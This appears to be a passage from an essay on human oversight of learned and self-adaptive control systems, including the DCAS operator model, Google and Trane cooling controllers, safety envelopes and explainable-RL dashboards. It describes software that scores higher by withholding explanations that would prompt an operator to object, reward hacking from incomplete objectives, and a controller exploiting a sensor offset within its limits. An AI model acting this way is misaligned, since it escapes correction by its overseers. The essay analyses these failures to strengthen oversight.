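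The model makes other simplifying assumptions that favor both automation and the operator. It assumes that automatic activation always succeeds, and that a failed attempt by the operator wastes time but does no harm. In practice, she could easily cut off some devices when she restarts nodes that are already collecting data. The model also assumes that her working time costs nothing and that calling her never raises her stress. Cámara and colleagues planned experiments with live operators.

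The most important limit for oversight is the operator's role. The researchers distinguish people who supply information, people who help decide and people who carry out changes, and they model only the third group. The software has already decided that the plant needs another node. If the operator ignores the message because she thinks the node is a mistake, the model records a failure, and 50 seconds later the software adds a node anyway. She can't prevent the change, so she is not an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. The researchers recognise that people may have motives that conflict with policy, and they propose making the operator a separate player in later versions of the game.

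The study addresses a narrower question than the one de Lemos raised five years later. It gives conditions under which a person improves the service. These are a useful corrective to the idea of a single point of no return, because under them the same software should call one operator and not another on the same night. The study does not establish when a person should be able to say no. Li and colleagues' survey of language models cites the 2015 work to support the view that human involvement is essential for trustworthiness, but the calculation concerns throughput and cost.

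### Better models of the person

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) later replaced some of these assumptions in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*. They treat the person as a player whom the automation does not control. They start from ACT-R, a psychology-based computer simulation of human perception and decision-making, and use a learning algorithm to turn its behaviour into a simpler model with a limited number of states. A second program then searches for a control strategy that avoids every unsafe state, whatever the modelled person does. If no such strategy exists, the designers must either learn more about the person or give the automation more powers.

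This is a stricter test than a good average score. In the driving example, the test is whether the car can stay safe with any driver the model allows, including an inattentive one. But a guarantee about the model holds for real drivers only as far as the model resembles them, and the algorithm learned only from simulated behaviour. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary. They had not yet applied the step that corrects the simple model when a test against the full simulation exposes a failure.

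Another weakness of the DCAS model is that it assumes stress stays fixed however often the software calls. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) drops that assumption for teams of people and software that sort items into two classes. In its model, the more items the software refers to a person, the less reliable her observations of each one become. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trace this effect over a working session in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In one of their curves, a person's accuracy starts at 90 percent, rises to 100 percent after a short warm-up and then falls towards 70 percent as she handles more cases. Only the cases that the software hands over move her along the curve.

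Handing a case to an expert adds to her fatigue, which can make her less accurate on later cases. A moderately hard image may be worth her attention while she is fresh, but if harder ones are coming, the software does better to save her for those. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a policy that makes this trade-off, within a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the person. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images. The people in these tests were again simulated, with error rates set by the fatigue curve and complete recovery between sessions.

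In DCAS, a designer wrote both strategies, and anyone can read when the software will send the text message. With Zhang and colleagues' method, the software also learns when to consult a person. This complicates human supervision of learned policies, because the rule for consulting that person becomes as hard to inspect as the rules they are meant to check.

Any plant that used such models would also need data on its operator's condition. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that monitoring fatigue means collecting sensitive data such as heart rate. An employer who had to update the formula's stress score every few minutes would be running medical surveillance of its staff. Employees might reasonably refuse, or learn that a high reading brings fewer calls.

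### When an explanation is worth its delay

An operator who knows why the software gave an instruction can do more than carry it out. In *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, Nianyu Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) extend the calculation to an operator on the loop. An explanation may help her judge how far to trust the system, but it also delays action, and she may still judge badly. The researchers therefore treat explaining as one more option for the software, defined by its content, effect and cost, and calculate whether it raises the expected utility.

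*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Nianyu Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to an operator who takes part in the changes. Its example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests until real readers cannot get through. According to a project report, *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* by Garlan and Schmerl (2020), whether to provide an explanation depends on the information the software has about the operator's capability and the resources needed to produce the explanation.

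In the invented plant, suppose an explanation takes 20 steps to read and raises the middle operator's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. Her node would start later, but the expected gain would still rise from 8.9 to 10.5, so the software should include the explanation. If the same text raised the best operator's chance only from 0.8 to 0.85, the expected gain would fall from 14.3 to 12.9, so the software should give her only the instruction.

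Advance notice can help in a similar way. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021), the software can warn an operator that a task is coming, so that she has time to understand its context before she acts. The software calculates when to send the notice and in what form, allowing for the chance that she ignores it. The example is a team of people and robots delivering goods. The approach is directly relevant to the unprepared pilots of Air France 447, though no system could have usefully warned them of a failure it did not predict.

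People also spend effort when they get no explanation. *Efficiently Explained*, which models a passenger in an automated vehicle, includes the effort she spends looking around for the cause of an unexpected manoeuvre that the vehicle hasn't explained. If an explanation comes too early, later events may push it out of her working memory. *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* adds personality traits to the model of the person, so two people with equal training might receive different amounts of explanation.

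These models all need an estimate of how much an explanation improves a person's performance. Experiments are needed to show whether people can follow an explanation of a learned policy at all, and how their attention changes over long periods of supervision.

*Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the approach on a realistic industrial control system whose operator can override the software's decisions. This is the most demanding application so far, and it comes much closer to oversight than the text message in DCAS. It is also awkward, because the software uses its own utility function to calculate whether its supervisor should learn the reasons for its decisions.

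### A value missing from the score

Like the web shop's reward, which did not depend on who got the slow pages, the DCAS score counts every request the same. One sensor might watch a gearbox that is starting to overheat while a hundred others record routine temperatures. If the gearbox sensor answers slowly, DCAS polls it less often, and total throughput improves. An operator who knew the reason for the change might object. But the utility function gives no credit for protecting the gearbox, so if an explanation would lead her to object, the software scores higher by not giving it. The explanation would only add a delay, followed by a judgement that lowers the score.

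Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse such an omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point the machine can gain more of one only by giving up some of another. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the machine could still give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute in its objective.

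Ending at the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for disaster. Suppose that, for every level of value, the set of achievable states worth at least that much to the person is closed and bounded. This means roughly that no achievable gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute. Then any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's total value below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough.

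Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. If the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and anyone who checked then would conclude that the objective worked. But if optimization continues and diversity and well-being can fall to zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1, lower than at the start. The starting values and the floor of zero are invented.

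DCAS, as Cámara and colleagues model it, is far from meeting these conditions. The software chooses between two ways of adding a node, and neither can reduce any quantity without limit. A small adaptation space protects against a bad utility function, but this protection weakens as software gains more options and more time to exploit them, and learning tends to increase both.

When a system has few options, an omission matters only if it reverses a choice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer simplifies by valuing each room at 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, this never makes the robot prefer a worse set of rooms to a better one. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the robot prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

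The same test works for the burden of interrupting an operator, which the calculation leaves out. In the invented plant, calling the middle operator beats automation by about 1.3 points, so the calculation gives the wrong answer if sparing a stressed employee the interruption is worth more than that. The margin for the best operator is 6.7 points, so a modest penalty for interruptions would not change the decision. Engineers could run this check on every value that someone suggests is missing to find which omissions are worth debating.

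Once the missing value is in the formula, somebody must still decide how much weight it gets, as with the web shop's penalty for slow pages. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an objective that includes every attribute still leads to catastrophe because the trade-offs between them are wrong, though the result depends heavily on which states are achievable. At the invented plant, if performance and cost counted equally, adding a node would lower the score no matter who installed it, and the highest-scoring plan would be to leave the new devices unread. A follow-up to the DCAS study, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (Camara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016), reports experiments in which different business preferences led to different results, and it treats setting those preferences as the owner's job.

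Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person change the objective at regular intervals in response to what the machine has done so far. In their model, this can benefit the person even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine's behaviour, because she can add a neglected attribute to the objective before the losses grow too large. On the recommendation site, she would add well-being once revenue had overtaken it.

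That is a different job from the DCAS operator's. The model includes an action for having her deploy a node, but none for having someone review whether 0.8 and 0.2 are still the right weights. If a designer added one, it would score as a delay with no benefit under the current weights. The software will never choose such a review, so something outside the calculation has to prompt it, such as a scheduled date, a legal duty or a complaint about a gearbox.

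## Google's cooling controller: from giving advice to taking control

The DCAS operator deploys a node because the software prompts her to. Staff in Google's data centres once worked in a similar way, checking and then applying the settings that a learned system recommended for the cooling equipment. Within two years they wanted to know whether the system could control the equipment without them.

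Servers turn electricity into heat, and a large data centre removes much of it with chilled water. People or software must choose the setpoints, which are targets for the cooling equipment, such as a water temperature. Google (2016) announced that a system built with its AI company DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. Critics later objected that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

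The staff were in the loop because they made every change to the settings themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* why this arrangement ended. The operators had learned from the recommendations, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But following the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. This is the developers' account of what the operators wanted, though it is plausible.

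The operators left the loop because the work was tedious, which can happen while a person's checks are still useful. Nobody at Google seems to have complained that the operators did harm, so this was not de Lemos's point of no return.

### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the 2018 controller reads thousands of sensors in the cooling system. Neural networks running in the cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. From billions of possible actions, the controller discards any whose estimated benefit is too uncertain. It then picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use within safety limits written by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits and carries them out without an operator's approval, which would otherwise be needed 288 times a day.

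Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Most of them run without anyone present.

| Mechanism | Person or code |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for broken safety limits | Code |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state if the controller breaks a limit | Code |
| Smooth transfer during a switch, to avoid sudden changes | Code |
| Two checks on each action, in the cloud and on site | Code, partly using limits that operators wrote |
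| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Code |
| Estimates of uncertainty, to exclude doubtful actions | Code |
| Written rules that take over when the controller is off | Code that people wrote earlier |
| Human override, which outranks any action by the controller | A person |

Only the override needs a person to act when something goes wrong, and that person must first recognise the problem, which may be difficult. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said he was amazed when the controller learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. If good actions regularly surprise experienced staff, surprise alone gives them little reason to use the override.

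At launch, the controller used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later it used about 30 percent less, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data. But they compare the controller with past performance and describe no parallel run under the old rules, so some of the gain could have other causes. They also deliberately gave up some savings by keeping the controller within a narrower operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

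### Two buildings on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later, better-controlled trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One cooling plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, a learned agent and Trane's written rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other than the written rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand.

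Every five minutes the agent generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them obeyed 59 limits on its actions, such as a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52°F. These limits held for certain, because a forbidden setting never entered the list. Another 24 limits applied to results, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and the agent could only predict whether it would meet those. It used ten neural networks and kept a combination *a* only if

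μ(*a*) + σ(*a*) ≤ *u*

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how widely they disagree, and *u* is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2 and a spread of 0.5 passes, at 44.7. One with an average of 44.6 and a spread of 0.6 fails, at 45.2, even though the average itself is within the limit. (The predictions are invented.) From what remained, the agent usually chose the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement.

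In 5 percent of decisions, the controller instead favoured promising actions that the networks disagreed about, because trying them produced useful data. That is about 14 experiments a day on a working plant. The experiments stayed within the same limits, but an operator would struggle to tell one from a mistake unless her display labelled it as an experiment.

The team had considered penalizing small violations instead of forbidding them, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty should be. The web shop's owner would have the same problem setting a penalty for slow pages. A limit is easier to get, because a building manager can say that 46°F is too warm without working out how much electricity a degree is worth.

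Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and it was simple to hand control back to them. The agent's choices took effect only after the building's operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or could not find any permitted action. DeepMind and the building-control provider could also each turn the agent off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

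### What went wrong in the trials

The usual accuracy figures did not reveal the worst problem. The written rules had rarely varied some settings, so networks trained on their records learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the settings. Their predictions were good, but an agent cannot choose settings using a model in which settings make no difference. The team found the fault by asking cooling experts what should happen in particular cases, such as turning off one of two chillers when demand is low, and checking whether the model's predictions matched. A combined score on dozens of such relationships became the main test for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team also stopped training on the records of the written rules, although they contained about ten times as much data as the agent's own records.

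Sensors drifted, stuck on one value or reported in the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only through close monitoring or because the agent had lost control of the plant. The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. That was too short for deciding how many chillers to run, since a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours, so the team went back to using written rules for that decision.

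Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts these trials as a real use of reinforcement learning but does not count the Google data-centre system. He argues that no public primary source establishes that the system used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence against him, but they do not describe how Google trained the earlier system. The savings do not show which method Google used either. A separate predictive controller cut cooling costs at Google's data centres by 17.9 percent, and reinforcement learning from past records has saved 14 to 21 percent of energy in another company's production data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization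 for Data Center*.

I don't think the label matters much for oversight. Both systems search through possible actions, so code can remove the forbidden ones before they reach the plant. Luo and colleagues found this easier than building a network that outputs an action directly and always stays within so many limits.

### Safety envelopes

A set of limits like this is often called a safety envelope. The machine can act freely within the limits people set. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, starts from a dilemma. Machine learning systems need human oversight because they can miss a change in context and attackers can fool them. But companies use these systems largely because they are fast and cheap, and waiting for a person to approve each decision gives up that advantage. With an envelope, people can work on the limits at their own pace without slowing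 the machine's individual decisions.

Engineers can sometimes prove that an envelope is safe. Manheim gives the example of a rule that each self-driving car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the full set of such rules, none will collide, whatever else their learned policies do. Such a proof requires complete knowledge of how the system behaves. A circuit breaker, such as the rule that halts trading when a price moves too far, requires almost no such knowledge but guarantees much less.

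Manheim proposes a compromise in which the limits change with conditions. Software monitors for unusual patterns and can stop the system or set suspicious data aside until somebody has reviewed it. People then decide, without having to hurry, whether to move the limits. A regulator or an industry body could set the limits instead of the company that runs the system.

The cooling systems have parts of what Manheim proposed. Their limits on settings are guaranteed to hold, and the automatic return to written rules is a circuit breaker. Google also intended to adjust its operating envelope over time. But its 2018 account describes no mechanism for alerting staff when the limits need review, which is the part of Manheim's proposal that matters most here. He knew of no existing system of the kind he proposed.

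### Who notices a bad limit

In the Trane trials, building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they struggled to list every limit in advance, which they had never had to do before. Luo and colleagues discovered some mistakes in the limits when these conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. They discovered others when a comparison showed that the written rules had produced a sensible action that the agent was forbidden to take.

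Both methods find limits that are too tight. A limit that is too loose causes no conflict and gives the agent more room to save energy. The agent will often use that room, because the permitted setting that uses the least energy tends to lie close to a limit.

One of the agent's discoveries shows how this could go wrong. The limit on water temperature was 45°F, measured by a master sensor. A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water that the master measured as 43°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master's reading to exactly 45°F. The team counts this as an improvement, and it was one if the master sensor was right. But if the master was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and every software check would still have passed. The envelope limited the sensor reading, and only someone who tested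 the sensor could know whether it also limited the actual temperature.

### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

Commercial products have kept much of the 2018 design. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's account, now runs Phaidra, which sells software that learns to control cooling, according to Phaidra's *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. Sacra, which profiles companies for investors, reports that the software first trains in "shadow mode", without making live decisions. Once it takes control, dashboards show operators every action with its expected savings and a measure of confidence. Staff can override it, and it returns to the plant's original control sequences if the network fails or the sensors drift.

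The analyst Smolaks (2025) reports in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* that another supplier, Vigilent, has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008. Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage, which it credits to guardrails and a fail-safe that switches to full cooling.

Researchers have also tried moving the human check earlier. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train several policies on a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with data from the real plant. They use the twin to test how each policy would behave, and experts verify the results before anything reaches the equipment. On a real data centre's cooling system, this saved up to 4.09 percent compared with conventional control. The experts' approval is only as reliable as the simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*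 (2026) warns that simplified assumptions about demand inflate simulated results, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

Eight years after Google's staff stopped carrying out the system's recommendations themselves, most data-centre operators remain unwilling to hand over control. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, asks operators every year what they would let a properly trained AI system do. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that 31 percent would let it change settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35 percent in 2025, while 71 percent would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms.

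Vendors expect faster change, though they have a commercial interest in it. In an Uptime Institute (2026) survey of 341 vendors, 37 percent thought that within a year their clients would rely on AI together with human intervention for all or most operational decisions.

Smolaks lists the operators' objections, including losing control, not seeing how the software decides, and having nobody accountable for the result. He thinks advisory tools could build confidence even though they save less energy than full control. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) similarly argues for explicit safety and plausibility checks in supercomputer cooling, instead of an opaque optimiser that operators would be reluctant to trust.

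### Releasing control in stages

Practitioners in other fields expect the same move from advice to control. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about generative AI in software. They normally kept a human in the loop, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, but said companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

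He had also seen a company's engineers extend a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle steered itself off course after the third obstacle in a test environment and had to be stopped with its kill switch.

Success at one stage is only limited evidence that the next will succeed. Before 2018, Google's staff carried out only recommendations that had passed a human check, so the results could not show what would happen if the system also carried out those that staff would have refused. Widening the operating range raises a similar problem. The networks learn mostly from settings inside the old range, and the Trane trials showed that a network may learn little about settings that rarely vary. Each extension therefore needs its own test, and someone must have the authority to refuse the extension.

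Staff also have to be able to take over if a later stage goes badly. In the Trane trials the written rules ran the plant every other day, so any fault in them would have shown up quickly. Under a permanent controller the rules might go unused for months while chillers clog, sensors drift and engineers replace equipment. A company could run the plant on the written rules one day in thirty. At a plant where the controller saves 13 percent, this would reduce the savings by about 0.4 of a percentage point, which seems a small loss for a fallback that is known to work.

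That would test the rules but give people little practice, because the rules are automatic too. Staff who may have to run the plant by hand would need separate drills. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls the loss of skill an often-overlooked operational risk. Experiments are needed to show how fast it happens. Companies can't count on hiring people who have the lost skills, since more than half of the operators in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues struggled to find qualified candidates.

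### Why cooling is an easy case

Cooling suits automatic control unusually well. The goal is to use less electricity, which a meter can measure. Temperatures usually change over minutes, which leaves time to reverse a bad decision. Full cooling is a safe fallback because it protects the servers, though it wastes electricity. Software that decides on benefit claims has no safe fallback, because refusing everyone and paying everyone would both do harm.

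Even so, the goal leaves out water. Cooling towers work by evaporating water, but the Trane trials rewarded the agent only for using less electricity. The data-centre industry's standard measure of efficiency, which divides a site's total power by the power its computers use, also leaves out water. In 2026, 53 percent of operators tracked their water use, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the rise to public pressure and new laws.

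Temperatures are also starting to change faster. Phaidra's product page *Liquid Cooling Agent* describes AI workloads in which many processors draw more power at once, too quickly for controls that wait for the temperature to rise. The company's agent monitors the power supply to the server racks and adjusts setpoints within seconds. Phaidra has an interest in describing the problem this way, but dense racks are becoming more common. Some 24 percent of operators had racks that draw 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19 percent in 2025. When setpoints change within seconds, an operator can't review a change before it takes effect, and the switch to full cooling has to work before she can respond to the alarm.

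## Whether people can follow a policy that the software has learned

Staff at Google's data centres could override the cooling controller at any time, but an override only helps if they can tell a bad decision from a good one. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why this is hard when a neural network makes the decisions. The reward may combine several competing goals, so engineers can't easily use it to predict what the software will do. Watching the system's actions doesn't reveal how it chooses them. And nobody can trace a particular decision to the numbers inside the network.

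### One decision in two parts

Engineers still write the reward by hand, and they can get it wrong. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, a tool that helps find such mistakes. It relies on reward decomposition, in which engineers split the reward into parts, called channels, and the software learns separate Q-values for each one. To choose an action, the software adds up each action's Q-values across the channels and takes the action with the highest total.

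Suppose the web shop's software has a channel for speed and a channel for cost, and has learned these values for a busy evening:

| Action | Speed | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | +3 | 0 | 3 |

The software adds the server. With an ordinary learned policy, the operator could see at most the two totals. Here she can also see that adding a server is 3 points better for speed and 2 points worse for cost, so the speed advantage outweighed the cost disadvantage by one point. XRL-DINE subtracts each channel's worst value from its other values and shows the results as a bar chart.

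The parts also show how much the choice between the two actions depends on the owner's priorities. If cost counted one and a half times as much, the two actions would tie at 3. This is only a rough guide, because the values estimate future reward under the current policy, and a new weight would change later decisions too.

Nobody can check every decision this way, so XRL-DINE also flags decisions where one channel strongly favours a different action from the one the software took. It then fills in a sentence template, which here would read that doing nothing is better for cost but speed matters more at the moment. Engineers set the threshold for a flag. Over 62,000 time steps of SWIM, the simulated web application, XRL-DINE flagged anything from almost no decisions to all of them, depending on the threshold.

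The name of the flag could mislead an operator. The flag marks a conflict between goals, and the software's choice may still have had a much higher total score than the alternatives. Feit and colleagues called such a decision an "important interaction". Metzger and colleagues later used much the same calculation but called the decision an "uncertain action", which an operator will probably take to mean that the alternatives scored almost as well.

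In the SWIM demonstration, the channels were user satisfaction, revenue and server costs, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. As traffic rose, the software cut optional content from 10 percent of requests to none and went from ten servers to eight. Adding servers scored higher on revenue for most of the episode, since spare capacity would have let the site show optional content again. At one point, making no change scored only slightly higher than adding a server overall, and the small cost channel accounted for the difference. An engineer who thinks the site should earn more at busy times can see from this which weights to reconsider.

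But the chart can show only the goals that are in the reward. In the earlier example of the shop's remote region, keeping the regional server earned 10 for speed and −4 for cost, while closing it earned 9.5 and −3. The chart would correctly show the operator that closing the server gains a point on cost and loses half a point on speed, but not that customers in one region bear the whole loss of speed.

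### What 54 people could read from the dashboard

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE's dashboard in early 2023 with 54 people recruited as software engineers. Most were students or researchers, and 11 percent worked in industry. The participants read a description of SWIM and the dashboard but did not see the reward function. They then answered eight single-choice questions about 21 time steps. The questions covered why the system was in a particular state, why the software had chosen one action over another and how certain it was, and which goals it was pursuing.

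The average score was 76 percent, compared with about 21 percent for guessing. A third of the participants answered everything correctly. Scores were lowest, at 61 and 63 percent, on two questions about why the software had preferred one action to another, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. Before the test, the researchers used control questions to check whether participants had understood the instructions. Only 22 of the 54 participants answered all the control questions correctly, and this group averaged 82 percent on the test.

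Participants took 1 minute 17 seconds per question on average. They averaged 0.67 correct answers per minute, or about a minute and a half per correct answer, which the paper's conclusion misstates as two thirds of a minute. Their ratings of the dashboard were 64 percent positive for usefulness and 53 percent positive for ease of use.

The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argued that a comparison would have been unfair because people without the dashboard could only have guessed. That is reasonable, but it also shows how narrow the test was. Participants had to find answers on the dashboard, but they did not have to judge whether the policy was bad.

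Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design for the journal version, which has the same title. They divided 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The 2023 study had not measured confidence, so it could not distinguish engineers who knew they were guessing from engineers who were sure of a wrong answer. A supervisor who is sure of a wrong answer is more dangerous than one who knows she is guessing, because she has no reason to check it.

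An earlier experiment suggests that splitting the reward may not be enough by itself. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 non-experts a program that had learned to play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for the different types of reward, some saw saliency maps, which highlight what the program is attending to, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the program significantly better than the control group. The participants were not engineers, so the result may not carry over to XRL-DINE's intended users, but operators of cooling plants and web shops are not usually experts in reinforcement learning either.

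### More trust, fewer catches

A rise in accuracy can hide a loss of oversight. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 decisions, 90 good and 10 bad, and an operator accepts or rejects each one.

| | Good decisions accepted | Bad decisions rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| With explanations | 88 | 1 | 89 |

The explanations have made her trust the system more. Because the system is usually right, her overall accuracy goes up by 14 points, although she now catches one bad decision instead of five. Automation bias could easily produce this pattern. A study of supervision therefore has to include bad decisions and report the results for them separately.

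Even an operator who judges single decisions well may miss a bad policy. Each explanation for closing the shop's regional server looks sensible, and the unfairness shows only in the pattern over many decisions. Operators also don't have time to study every decision. If a system acts once a minute and answering a question about one action takes 77 seconds, an operator who examines every action falls further behind with each one.

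A more direct test would give engineers several running systems and plant a fault in the reward of some of them. Half the engineers would have the dashboard. The researchers would record how many faulty policies each group found, how many sound ones it stopped, and how long each group took. XRL-DINE might do well, since it is meant to help people debug rewards, but a score on questions about 21 time steps can't show that it would.

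### What-if explanations and chatbots

Another way to explain a decision is to describe a similar situation in which the software would have decided differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that generates these "counterfactual" explanations. The paper applies it to a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where a learned controller decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. One method looks for changes in past actions that would have led to a different decision, and another looks for future changes that could lead to one.

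The four methods in the library produced an explanation for 99 of 100 test situations. The fastest took less than a millisecond per explanation after about 14 to 16 hours of training, but 18 percent of its scenarios were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three search through sequences of actions in the simulator. All their scenarios were possible, but an explanation took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes. That would be quick enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, but much too slow for one that changes setpoints within seconds. The search also needs a simulator that can return to any earlier situation, which the operator of a real plant may not have.

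These tests measured the explanations, not what people did with them. *ACTER* (2024) reports a study in which non-experts saw car crashes in a simulated highway task, along with counterfactual explanations of how different earlier actions would have avoided them. The explanations did not help people diagnose or correct the failures. The study built on a finding from other kinds of machine learning that counterfactual explanations can increase false confidence. Gajcin and colleagues cite a controlled study in which counterfactuals did improve users' understanding of a learned policy. Both results can be true, because someone may learn to predict what a program will do without learning to repair it.

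Metzger and colleagues wrote that XRL-DINE still lacked conversation and suggested adding a language model. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023), by Metzger, Bartel and Laufer, presents such a system, Chat4XAI. Developers and users can ask it in ordinary language about a decision. According to paluno (2023), the institute where it was developed, Chat4XAI should support development and contribute to "greater trust and legal certainty".

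*TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers users' questions about a learned controller for an industrial process. The system first runs an explanation tool. A language model then receives the question, a description of the plant, the tool's results and instructions for reading its charts, and writes the reply. The reply is thus one model's interpretation of a chart that summarises another model, and either the summary or the interpretation can be wrong. In the log-analysis study that Li and colleagues cite, engineers gave high ratings to the explanations of a language model that detected anomalies poorly, so users' approval is a poor check on such replies. An operator should at least be able to open the chart behind the answer.

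### When the software replaces its own model

Even a correct explanation can go out of date. A learned model becomes less accurate when the data or surroundings change, which is known as drift. In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) add a second layer above the managing system to detect drift and retrain the model.

One of their test systems is DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered sensors that pass messages to a central gateway by radio. Every eight minutes, a learned model predicts the energy use and message loss of 216 possible configurations, and the software picks the one with the best score:

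score = 0.2 × energy preference + 0.8 × delivery preference

The energy preference is 1 below 13 millicoulombs and 0 above 13.4. The delivery preference falls in a straight line from 1, when no messages are lost, to 0, when all of them are. In this invented comparison, construction machinery near the network starts to cause radio noise:

| Configuration | Energy | Loss before | Score before | Loss with noise | Score with noise |
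|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 12.9 | 10% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.68 |
| High power | 13.5 | 5% | 0.76 | 8% | 0.74 |

High power is now better. But the model has little data on such noise and still predicts a 10 percent loss at low power, so the software keeps using low power while 40 percent of messages are lost.

In each cycle, the second layer stores the conditions, the state of the managing system and the action it took. Periodically, it tests whether recent data differ significantly from the known data. If they do, it labels the recent data as a new learning task, collects the relevant records, and retrains the model or trains another one. In the example, the new model would predict the heavy losses and the software would switch to high power. Gheibi and Weyns tested the approach on DeltaIoT for sudden drift and on a gas delivery system for gradual drift.

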